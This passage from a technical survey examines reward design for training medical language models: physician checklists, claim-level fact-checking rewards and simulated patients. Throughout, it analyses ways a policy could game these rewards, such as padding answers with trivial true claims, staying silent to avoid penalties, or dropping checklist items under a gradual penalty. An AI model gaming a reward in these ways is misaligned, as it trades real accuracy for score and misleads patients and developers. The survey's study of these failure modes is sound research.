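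Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, worked on a different decision, whether a scan is appropriate for a given patient. The American College of Radiology publishes expert ratings with written justifications, and the researchers broke these into short claims. Their reward multiplies correctness by agreement with the experts:

R = correct · (1/N) Σ max_j cos(gᵢ, mⱼ)

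Correct is 1 if the model's label matches the guideline and 0 if not. Each gᵢ is the vector for one of the N expert claims, each mⱼ is the vector for a sentence of the model's reasoning, and cos is the similarity between two vectors. If the best matches for three expert claims are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is their average, 0.7, for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, however good the reasoning. A correct label with irrelevant reasoning gets a small reward.

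They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 70% of 1,800 rated cases. With the usual answer and format reward, its F1 averaged over the three labels was 33.5, below the 36.7 of supervised fine-tuning. Adding summaries of the research behind the guideline raised F1 to 45.6, and the reasoning reward raised it further to 51.6. Two thirds of the 18-point gain thus came from the summaries. On four conditions absent from training, the lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank to 1.2 points (44.5 against 43.3). The researchers acknowledge that similarity between vectors can miss logical errors. For example, a sentence that recommends a scan and one that advises against it may well use nearly the same words.

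### Beyond the exam

Gains on exams may not carry over to consultations. An exam case supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer, while a patient may leave out the fact that matters, and the best reply may be a question. Pan and colleagues report that MedVLM-R1 did substantially worse without answer options, even with the same kind of image. HuatuoGPT-o1 trained mostly on open questions, but its gains were measured on standard tests with fixed answers, so they are weak evidence of how it would talk to a patient. MediX-R1's results are somewhat encouraging, since its largest advantages over other models were on open tasks such as summaries and reports. Those tasks still involve single replies, and rewards for whole consultations or for several qualities of an open answer need a different design.

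It is also unclear how much the image models' answers depend on the image. A direct test would be to hide the scan or swap it for another patient's and measure how far accuracy falls. The papers on MedVLM-R1, Med-R1 and ChestX-Reasoner report no such test. MedVLM-R1's answer about the spine suggests it used the image to identify the body part, but a model could do that and still choose the disease from the wording of the options.

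*MedAD-R1* (2026) directly rewards reasoning that uses the image. A 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scores each piece of reasoning on five criteria, including whether it is based on what the image shows and whether it supports the answer. This rewards the quality of the reasoning, which an answer key cannot check, but the reward is only as good as a small model's own reading of the scan.

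## How are physicians' checklists turned into a reward?

Unlike an exam answer, a good reply to a worried patient has to do several things at once, such as naming danger signs, asking for a missing fact and avoiding harmful advice. A rubric is a checklist of these things. Turning it into a reward takes four steps:

1. A physician or a language model writes criteria for the prompt.
2. Each criterion gets a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
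3. A judge, usually a language model, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A formula combines the marks into one number.

Most work of this kind builds on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. *Baichuan-M2* reports that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about ten per conversation. The criteria cover five aspects of an answer, including completeness and communication, and the conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but the same kind of checklist can also be used to train them.

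### From marks to a number

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. An illustrative checklist has three criteria:

- tells the parent to get medical care at once (+10)
- asks how high the temperature is (+5)
- recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children (−8)

HealthBench divides the points earned by the points available:

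score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and aᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The sum of the positive weights is 15 here. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes the successor to Baichuan-M2, uses a different formula, in which the worst possible answer scores 0 and the best scores 1:

R = (Σ wᵢaᵢ + P) / Σ|wᵢ|

P is the total size of the penalties, here 8, and Σ|wᵢ| adds up all the weights without their signs, here 23.

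| Answer | HealthBench | Baichuan-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby for care, nothing else | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Sends the baby for care, but recommends aspirin | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Meets no criterion, good or bad | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Only recommends aspirin | −0.53 | 0.00 |

Adding P has the same effect as giving points for every fault the answer avoids, so a useless but harmless reply earns 0.35.

Both formulas normalise the score, putting checklists of different lengths on one scale. One prompt may offer 20 points and another 150. Baichuan-M2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so with raw points, the 150-point prompt could influence the policy several times as strongly as the 20-point one because its checklist was longer.

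Baichuan-M3's score is HealthBench's score shifted and rescaled, so the two formulas lead to the same training on any one prompt under the usual version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The scale of the score matters again if developers add a second reward. Baichuan-M2 adds a bonus for short answers, because a checklist rewards a model for covering everything that might earn a point. The bonus is 4/√n for an answer of n tokens, so it is 0.2 at 400 tokens and 0.1 at 1,600. A bonus that small would have little effect beside a reward of 150 points. Answers in the lowest-scoring fifth of a group get no bonus, and no answer gets one until the group as a whole scores well enough.

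Clipping, which replaces negative scores with zero, is more harmful because it can hide differences between bad answers. If training clipped every answer's HealthBench score, the last two rows of the table would tie, and the policy could not learn from them that recommending aspirin is worse than saying nothing useful. HealthBench clips only the final average, but this can still hide differences between models. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), almost every method of training 7- or 14-billion-parameter models scored zero on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of 1,000 conversations, so the paper also reports unclipped scores.

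### Checklists as a training signal

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They built a set of 20,000 medical prompts, and GPT-4o wrote the criteria using a reference answer. They then trained the model using GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The checklist has seven criteria, each with an importance label that the team turned into a weight:

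| Label | Weight | Criteria in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Uses the right formula; recommends about 150 units |
| Important | 0.7 | Explains why the first dose is partial; shows the calculation and the adjusted dose; uses the patient's data |
| Optional | 0.3 | Interprets the blood result |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data but recommends all 780 units, a dose five times too high, meets two criteria with a combined weight of 1.7. Its reward is therefore 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32.

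Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but it is less transparent because the rating can't be traced to particular criteria.

In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

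| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge's rating, with an AI-written checklist | 32.0 |
| Judge's rating, with an AI-written checklist based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Judge's rating, with the physicians' checklist | 34.8 |

Checklists that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' own. When the model wrote them without reference answers, they did no better than showing the judge a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest checklist method as significantly better. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter a good deal, whether the judge receives it as a checklist or an answer.

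The exact weights seem to matter less. Removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2 to 38.8, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. These differences may be unreliable, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9 in one experiment and 37.2 in another. Using a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt did worse than using criteria written for each prompt.

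### Producing criteria at scale

Physicians cannot write ten criteria for every prompt in a large training set. The developers of *Baichuan-M2* first asked language models to write them, but the criteria were too uniform and missed important points in some cases. They then divided the work between experts and models:

1. Medical experts decided what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, questioning, treatment and empathy.
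2. Language models wrote many candidate criteria.
3. Experts chose the ones that suited each case and gave each a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.
4. Language models used these examples to produce a larger set.
5. A smaller model trained on the result, so that it could write new checklists cheaply during reinforcement learning.

To test this smaller model, called the rubric generator, experts selected criteria for 100 cases and the generator wrote its own for the same cases. GPT-4.1 compared the two sets and found 92.7% agreement. Two criteria counted as agreeing if they belonged to the same dimension, meaning they had the same general purpose, regardless of their weights. A criterion about asking how long chest pain has lasted might match one about asking whether it spreads to the arm, because both concern taking a history. The test therefore shows that the generator covers the right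 topics, but not that its criteria check for the right facts. The experts had also chosen from criteria written by a language model, which probably made agreement easier to reach.

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process and produced about 110,000 checklists, 27% of them medical. A language model first writes criteria while looking at a sample answer, since criteria written from the prompt alone tend to be generic. The researchers then merge lists from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that one model can supply criteria another misses. Finally, a model examines two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. These harder criteria are useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets full marks.

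The team trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the medical checklists. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 60.9 with checklists that a single model wrote in one go, and to 66.2 with the full process, so the simple version produced most of the gain. With some imitation training beforehand, the score reached 69.3, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

The quality of the checklists still matters. When Li and colleagues kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the criteria with their own, the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The gain may come partly from having more criteria, since their medical checklists average over 30 and the earlier ones 7.5. The choice of judge also affects the score, which was 60.3 after training with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.2 with a 120-billion-parameter one.

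### Why penalties cause trouble

Negative criteria, which describe what an answer should not do, are easy to misread. If the negative criterion is "recommends aspirin", the judge should mark it as met when the answer recommends aspirin. But when Baichuan-M2's judge was asked whether an answer conformed to such a criterion, it often assessed whether the answer was good instead. Baichuan-M2 now uses separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

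A checklist criterion can also have the wrong sign. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Chat a sample checklist to follow when writing criteria for thousands of prompts. The sample concerns a parasitic skin disease, and it deducts 8 points from an answer for saying that confirming the diagnosis is crucial. That is good advice, so the minus sign looks like a mistake. The team had language models check the new criteria against the original case reports, and removed 11.6% of the criteria. A senior medical student then found faults in 4 of 130 remaining checklists, so the mistake in the sample does not seem to have spread widely.

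Gunjal and colleagues try to avoid the problem by wording faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that every weight is positive. Like Baichuan-M3's formula, this gives points for avoiding faults. However, their bicarbonate example does not follow this rule. Its pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks", which, with a positive weight, would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

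Li and colleagues dropped all penalties. Their model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without them and 63.2 with them, and they attribute the difference to judges' poor accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2 either way. Neither result shows that training without penalties is safe, because the average score can rise even if a few more answers are harmful.

### Making safety outweigh everything else

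Even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, points for an answer's other merits can offset the penalty for harmful advice in a weighted sum. In the fever example, a reply that sends the baby for care and asks about the temperature but also recommends aspirin scores 0.47 by HealthBench's formula, while a harmless reply that only asks about the temperature scores 0.33.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, designed a reward that rules out this trade. They divide the criteria into three groups and calculate

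r = min(S₁ + α·S₂, 1 + β) − λ·S₃

S₁ is the weighted share of basic medical criteria that the answer meets, S₂ is the number of bonus criteria, such as empathy, that it meets, and S₃ is the number of safety violations. α sets the value of each bonus, and β limits how far bonuses can lift the reward above 1. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so an answer with a violation cannot score above zero.

With illustrative values of β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, and aspirin counted as a safety violation, the reply with aspirin scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while the harmless one still scores 0.33. This ordering may be wrong, because the harmless reply does not advise taking a baby with a fever to a doctor. The veto covers only the dangers on the safety list, so whoever writes the criteria has to decide whether to list the omission of urgent advice.

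Geng and colleagues also trained a reward model to judge one criterion at a time. A pair of answers with K criteria becomes K training examples, each labelled with the answer that does better on that criterion. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_better, c) − r(x, y_worse, c))

which is the usual preference loss with the criterion c as an extra input. If one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, the reward model learns both facts instead of a single overall verdict. But such a score is only relative, so the formula for r also needs some cut-off to turn it into a count of violations.

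To build the training data, three language models answered 50,000 medical prompts and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria. Medical professionals corrected the criteria in batches of 500, and their corrections became examples for the next batch. GPT-4.1 then marked the answers.

The reward model agreed with licensed physicians on which of two answers was better overall in 86.6% of test cases, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for the model it started from. It detected 86.8% of safety violations, and 91.5% of the violations it flagged were real. Under a veto, a missed violation goes unpenalised, and a false alarm cancels all the credit a safe answer would otherwise earn.

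According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%. These figures match the reward model's improvement in comparing answers, not a change in the answers the trained policy writes. The evidence for the policy is more modest, a HealthBench score of 53.6 compared with 46.3 for the same starting model trained with the method of *Rubrics as Rewards*. A total score does not show how often the policy still gives unsafe advice.

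### Results on HealthBench

When OpenAI released HealthBench Hard, no model scored above 32. Baichuan-M2, with 32 billion parameters, reached 34.7 in 2025, behind only GPT-5 at 46.2. Baichuan-M2's successor reached 44.4. Baichuan-M2's training also included medical texts, two million examples to imitate and rewards for correct final answers, so one cannot tell from its score how much the checklists contributed.

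In a separate comparison on 57 difficult cases from Chinese hospitals, medical experts preferred Baichuan-M2 to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B most clearly for communication, in 67% of evaluations. For safety, they preferred it in 34%, which was still more often than they preferred gpt-oss-120B, but by a narrower margin.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about the checklists, because they trained the same model with different rewards. For exam questions, the reward is based on an answer key. For open questions, which GPT-5 Chat wrote from published case reports, the reward is the score on a checklist of up to eight criteria. A judge model with 8 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4.1's marks, marks each answer against the criteria. The table shows the results for a starting model of the same size.

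| Reward | HealthBench | Medbullets (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Answer key only | 24.2 | 64.5 |
| Checklists only | 63.7 | 44.8 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 |

Training on the answer key barely improved open answers, and training on checklists improved exam scores much less than the answer key did. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam, checklists raised the score only from 11.7 to 12.5. The two rewards thus improve largely different skills, and a model trained on both scored about as well on each kind of test as one trained on the reward suited to it. The combined training used twice as many examples, which may explain its small lead on HealthBench.

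HuatuoGPT-3 also uses answers from another model, the teacher, but without a separate imitation stage. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward scores them together with one answer that the teacher wrote in advance. If the teacher's answer scores higher than all eight, it replaces one of them at random. Otherwise it is left out, so the policy learns from the teacher only where the teacher is still better.

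Teacher answers often contain words to which the policy assigns a very low probability. In earlier methods of this kind, the training signal for a word shrinks with its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.001 gets about a thousandth of the signal that imitation would give it. Chen and colleagues remove this scaling for words with a probability below 0.1, and stop raising a word's probability once it reaches about 0.13.

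Reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 22.1 to 59.8. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, the score reached 67.2, so most of the improvement came from the rewards. A much weaker teacher worked nearly as well, at 66.0, while imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave 64.5. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, keeping all of its answers throughout training instead of dropping outdated ones lowered the score from 65.4 to 52.7, close to the teacher's own 51.9.

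The team used more data for the final models, including 20,000 checklists from *RubricHub*. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 70.1 on HealthBench and 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of clinicians' tasks that deducts points for long answers. The model it started from had scored 55.5 and 33.3, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 and 62.5.

HuatuoGPT-3 was trained on checklists in HealthBench's style, so it had practice writing the kind of answer that scores well on HealthBench. Its HealthBench score does not mean that it knows more medicine than GPT-6 Astra, which led by 64.4 to 48.1 on MedXpertQA. GPT-6 Astra also scored slightly lower on HealthBench than the older GPT-5.2, which suggests that the test measures more than general ability.

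A high score on HealthBench does not guarantee a high score on HealthBench Professional. The 8-billion-parameter model from the experiments and the smaller of the two final models, which has 9 billion parameters, both scored 67.2 on HealthBench. On HealthBench Professional, the 8-billion model scored 37.1 and the 9-billion model scored 68.3. The 9-billion model was built from a newer starting model with more training data, and it may also have written shorter answers.

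## How can each medical claim in an answer be checked and rewarded?

A checklist covers only what its writer anticipated. A reply about the feverish baby could meet every criterion and still state that 39 °C is a normal temperature at six weeks. Checklists can even encourage such errors. According to *Baichuan-M3*, a model that already meets the common criteria adds rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which raises the risk of false statements.

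To compute a claim-level reward, a program splits the answer into claims (single statements that can be true or false on their own), compares each with a trusted source, and turns the verdicts into a number. For example, "Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so don't take it if you're allergic to them" contains the claims that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that people allergic to penicillins should not take amoxicillin. The second claim must name the drug and the allergy because the checker reads it without the rest of the sentence.

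### Notes checked against the conversation

The trusted source is easiest to choose when a model writes up a consultation, since the note should record what the doctor and patient said. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this task with GRPO:

1. Before training, GPT-4o lists the claims in each conversation.
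2. The policy writes three notes for the conversation.
3. GPT-4o lists the claims in each note. Precision P is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall R is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains.
4. The reward is ten times the F1 of the two:

r = 10 · 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims. A note covers 13 of them and makes 15 claims of its own, one of them invented. Its precision is 0.93 and its recall is 0.65, so its reward is 7.7. Adding one missing claim would raise the reward to 8.0, slightly more than the 7.9 it would reach if the invented claim were deleted. The formula gives every claim equal weight, whether it concerns a penicillin allergy or a recent holiday.

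The team trained on 800 conversations and tested on 200 others, and also on a separate collection called ACI-Bench.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.844 → 0.899 | 0.646 → 0.692 | 0.732 → 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.886 → 0.908 | 0.652 → 0.697 | 0.753 → 0.788 |

The gains are modest, and the trained notes still leave out about 30% of the claims. GPT-4o's claim scoring was both the reward and the main test, so part of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4o scores claims. GPT-5 also compared notes from before and after training, but no clinician rated them. According to the abstract, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for factuality. In the detailed results, however, the two were almost equal on factuality, and the trained notes were ahead on completeness and brevity.

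*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a simpler, related reward, an F1 score for medical concepts. Concepts are easier to compare than whole claims, but a score that used only concepts could not distinguish "reports chest pain" from "denies chest pain".

### Baichuan-M3's fact checker

When a patient asks a general question, the answer can't be checked against a conversation, so the checker has to find evidence. Baichuan-M3's developers first used GPT-5 to extract claims, but it was too slow to run during training, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. This extractor resolves pronouns, removes duplicates, and skips wrong exam options that an answer only repeats, because these would otherwise count as false claims.

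The extractor found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for an untrained model of the same size. A version four times larger reached only 73.0%. So more than a quarter of the claims in an answer may never reach the checker, and the policy isn't penalised for any that are false. GPT-5's list also lacked 45.6% of the extractor's claims. Some of these may be real claims that GPT-5 overlooked, and others may be spurious.

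A second model then repeatedly searches medical sources, such as clinical guidelines, until it rates the evidence as sufficient. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually. Answers to the same question repeat many of the same facts, so the developers store past verdicts and reuse them when a new claim matches a stored one word for word or when the two claims' vectors are close enough. This cuts searches by about 85%.

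*Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that vector matching may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. For example, the standard limit for acetaminophen in adults is 4 g a day, and 6 g a day can damage the liver. A claim that adults can take up to 6 g differs from the correct claim by only one digit, so it might also be marked "supported". The paper says that a later step, which merges similar claims, deals with this problem. But that step also relies on vector similarity, so it seems more likely to repeat the mistake than to correct it.

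### Padding and silence

The obvious way to use the verdicts is to subtract the share of false claims from the reward:

R = R_task − α · (false claims / all claims)

R_task is the reward for the answer's other qualities, here the checklist score, and α sets the size of the penalty. If two of ten claims are false, the share of false claims is 20%. Adding ten true but trivial claims, such as "the heart pumps blood", lowers the share to 10% but leaves both errors in place. Correcting one error would also lower it to 10%, so padding reduces the penalty as much as correcting an error does, and it is probably easier to learn.

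Experiments outside medicine show this. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with several versions of a claim reward, then used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | True claims (%) | True claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
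| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Share of true claims | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Share and number of true claims | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Share of true claims and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Rewarding both the share and the number of true claims produced the most accurate and detailed answers, but also the least useful ones. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward, given when a language model judges an answer better than a reference model's, removed most of the incentive to add off-topic facts, with little loss of accuracy.

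A model can also reduce its share of false claims by saying less. If it keeps only the two safest of its ten claims, the share can drop to zero. But omissions can be dangerous in medicine. An answer about methotrexate for arthritis may contain no false claims but fail to say that the drug is taken weekly, not daily, and taking it daily can be fatal.

Cutting claims is not always bad. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward on general questions that gave 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise, so a model could not raise a score of 0 by adding more claims. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong. But this result depended on the KL penalty. In one experiment, the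 model gave short, uninformative answers with a coefficient of 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

An all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for correcting one of two errors. When medical answers are long, every answer in a group may often contain an error, so all of them receive the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

### A penalty that switches on gradually

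Baichuan-M3's reward tries to prevent both padding and silence. It first merges claims with similar vectors, so that repeating a fact in different words adds nothing, and then calculates a weighted penalty:

R_fact = − Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ

The sum runs over the merged claims. Here wₖ is the weight of claim k, and bₖ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported.

Merging solves only part of the padding problem. If the ten trivial claims all restate one fact, they count as one, and the share of false claims is 2 in 11, or 18%. If they state ten different facts, the share still drops to about 10%.

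The weight wₖ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. It is meant to penalise errors in central statements more than errors in marginal ones, but similarity does not measure clinical importance. "The heart pumps blood" would get close to the maximum weight if it appeared as a sentence of its own. A wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence would probably get a lower weight, because the rest of the sentence lowers the similarity.

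To discourage silence, the penalty depends on how good the answer is otherwise:

R = R_task + λ · R_fact, with λ = σ(10 · (R_task − 0.85) / 0.2)

Here, σ is the squeezing function from the preference loss. The value of λ is close to 0 when the checklist reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The table applies the formula to answers in which 20% of the weighted claims are false.

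| Checklist reward | Share of penalty applied (λ) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

An answer that does better on the checklist can therefore receive a lower total reward. If a fifth of the claims in each answer are false, one that scores 0.80 on the checklist receives a higher total than one that scores 0.95. Such reversals are possible whenever false and uncertain claims make up more than 8% of the weighted total of claims. That is about the average for Baichuan-M3 trained without the penalty, so many answers may have been in this range. A policy could raise its reward by removing false claims, as the developers intend, or by leaving out something the checklist asks for.

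The developers tested the whole design in an experiment with three training runs from the same starting point:

- With the checklist reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08.
- With the simple penalty on the share of false claims, hallucinations fell, but the HealthBench score dropped severely.
- With merging, weighting and the gradual penalty, the hallucination rate fell to about 0.035 and the HealthBench score was about 0.665.

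This is good evidence that the design avoids the worst effects of the simple penalty, but it does not show which part is responsible, because the third run changed everything at once. The paper describes 0.665 as close to where the checklist-only run started, so the penalty may have cancelled most of the improvement the checklists alone would have brought.

The final model shows a similar trade-off. It scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a version trained without the fact reward, but it made fewer refuted claims (2.45% compared with 4.68%) and fewer uncertain ones (2.07% compared with 3.64%). For this test, the developers used GPT-5 to extract the claims and ran a new search for each one, so errors in the stored verdicts cannot explain the improvement, although language models still did all the checking.

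### What happens to weak answers

When the checklist reward is below 0.75, an answer full of false claims receives almost the same total reward as an equally complete answer with none. *Baichuan-M3* defends this as a curriculum in which the model learns to reason before it learns to avoid false claims. The argument makes sense for prompts on which the model improves, because the penalty for false claims begins to apply once its answers pass 0.75.

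But λ depends on each answer's score, not on how long training has lasted. If a prompt is so hard that the policy never scores above 0.75, the penalty never applies to it. These are probably the prompts on which the model knows least and is most likely to make things up. The policy may still apply caution learned from easier prompts, and the fall in the overall rate suggests that it does to some extent. A direct test would compare false claims in the trained model's low-scoring and high-scoring answers, which the paper does not do.

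In *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), an answer earns credit for being correct only if its claims are supported. The 7-billion-parameter model searches guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, writes a list of claims with citations, and then answers an exam question. A separate network estimates the probability that each citation supports its claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward is the average score. Otherwise, the faithfulness reward is −0.5 and the model gets no credit for a correct answer. Well-supported claims therefore cannot offset a poorly supported one. For example, nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10 average 0.87, but the model still receives the penalty and loses the credit.

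| Training | Exam accuracy (%) | Claims without a supporting citation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Answer and faithfulness, no condition | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |

Strictness did not reduce accuracy here. The hard condition may have worked because the model had already learned from filtered examples to cite its sources and could look up what it did not know. Baichuan-M3 had to write long answers from memory, so penalising its weak answers just as strictly might not have worked.

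A model can cite a supporting source without having used it. To test whether the model relied on its sources, the team replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the fully trained model and by 5 for the model trained only on answers, so the full reward seems to have made the model rely more on its evidence.

### Claims about a patient's own report

A true claim can still be useless to the patient who asked. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain medical reports that patients had uploaded, and it rewards a claim only if it is both supported and relevant to the report or the question. The checker searches drug labels, textbooks and guidelines. If it finds no direct evidence, it may still accept a claim as medical consensus, whereas Baichuan-M3's penalty treats uncertain claims as false. G-CARL is therefore less likely to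 penalise common knowledge, but it relies more on the checking model's own medical knowledge.

To discourage very short answers, each case has a target number of valid claims, K. The reward combines precision with coverage of the target:

P = valid claims / all claims
C = valid claims / K, or 1 if that is smaller
R_fact = 2PC / (P + C)

With a target of eight, the earlier examples come out as follows.

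| Answer | Share of false claims | G-CARL's claim reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight valid claims, two false | 20% | 0.89 |
| The same, plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 10% | 0.57 |
| Two valid claims only | 0% | 0.40 |
| Eight valid claims only | 0% | 1.00 |

Irrelevant padding and silence now both lower the reward, but relevant padding can still raise it. If the ten extra claims correctly restate normal values from the patient's report, 18 of 20 claims are valid and the reward rises from 0.89 to 0.95, even though both errors remain.

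A second reward uses a weighted checklist for each case, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts and clinicians revise. The checklist covers whether the answer addresses the patient's concern and explains things clearly, and it subtracts points for pitfalls such as dismissiveness. In the total reward, the claims have a weight of 0.4, the checklist 0.3 and a fixed format for the reasoning 0.3.

Xie and colleagues trained on 2,200 cases and tested on 250. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of supported claims rose from 93.5% to 96.6%, and the share of checklist items met rose from 60.7% to 72.2%. The claim and checklist rewards worked better together. With the format reward and only one of them, the model met 63% or 64% of the checklist items. Without the search for evidence, the share of supported claims was 94.3%, so most of that gain depended on the search.

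These tests resemble the rewards, but three clinicians also compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They generally preferred G-CARL's answers to those from supervised fine-tuning and from training on a judge's overall score. In the two comparisons the paper highlights, they preferred G-CARL by 136 cases to 85 and by 106 to 64. In one case, a patient's haemoglobin was 58 g/L, which is severe anaemia. The supervised fine-tuned model called it mild, while G-CARL described it correctly.

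## How is a consultation of many turns rewarded?

In a consultation, the model has to ask for facts that an uploaded medical report would provide at the start. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, describes a simulated 33-year-old woman whose lips have swollen overnight. She mentions a blood pressure pill but names it only if the doctor asks. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat.

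The trained model asked for the name of the pill and made the right diagnosis. It also asked about smoking, dental work and insect bites. With a single reward at the end, training makes all these questions more likely, although the one about the pill contributed most to the diagnosis. If the model had got the diagnosis wrong, training would have made its good questions less likely too. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as conversations get longer.

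### Simulated patients

Nobody could supply enough real patients for this kind of training, so a second language model plays the patient. In *Baichuan-M2*, each simulated patient has a script with a medical history from anonymised records, a personality and a social background. A patient who is short of money, for instance, may refuse an expensive treatment. Large models played these roles well but cost too much to run during training, and small ones had three faults:

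- They revealed facts nobody had asked for, so the doctor model could score well without learning to ask.
- They contradicted their scripts. If a patient denies a fever that is in the script, sound reasoning can lead to a wrong diagnosis and a low reward.
- They ended the conversation too early or failed to end it.

Three modules share the work. The Affective Unit writes a reply in character, the Fact Unit checks it against the script, and the Termination Gate ends the conversation at a set point, such as when the doctor model gives a diagnosis.

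Without such checks, simulated patients can very often leak information they should withhold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ClinVerse*, built a training environment from 150,000 hospital cases and asked simulated patients for such information. A patient model that could see the whole record disclosed it 47.2% of the time, and 87.0% when the questions were about tests. These rates fell to 5.7% and 13.5% after the team hid the diagnosis and test results from the patient model and had it check each reply before sending it.

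Giving simulated patients personalities makes them more realistic but can also make them less reliable. In Baichuan-M2's tests, patients played by the general model DeepSeek-V3 stuck less closely to their records and gave away more private details when they had personalities. Baichuan-M2's own simulator avoided this, but its consultations were still hard to reproduce when patients took the initiative.

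*Baichuan-M3* switched to passive patients, who answer questions but volunteer little. Three quarters of the training consultations start from the beginning. The rest start partway through, just after the patient has interrupted with an anxious question, and the doctor model must answer it and then return to taking the history. Using passive patients makes training steadier, but the model gets little practice with patients who ramble or steer the conversation.

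### Baichuan-M3's stages and step penalties

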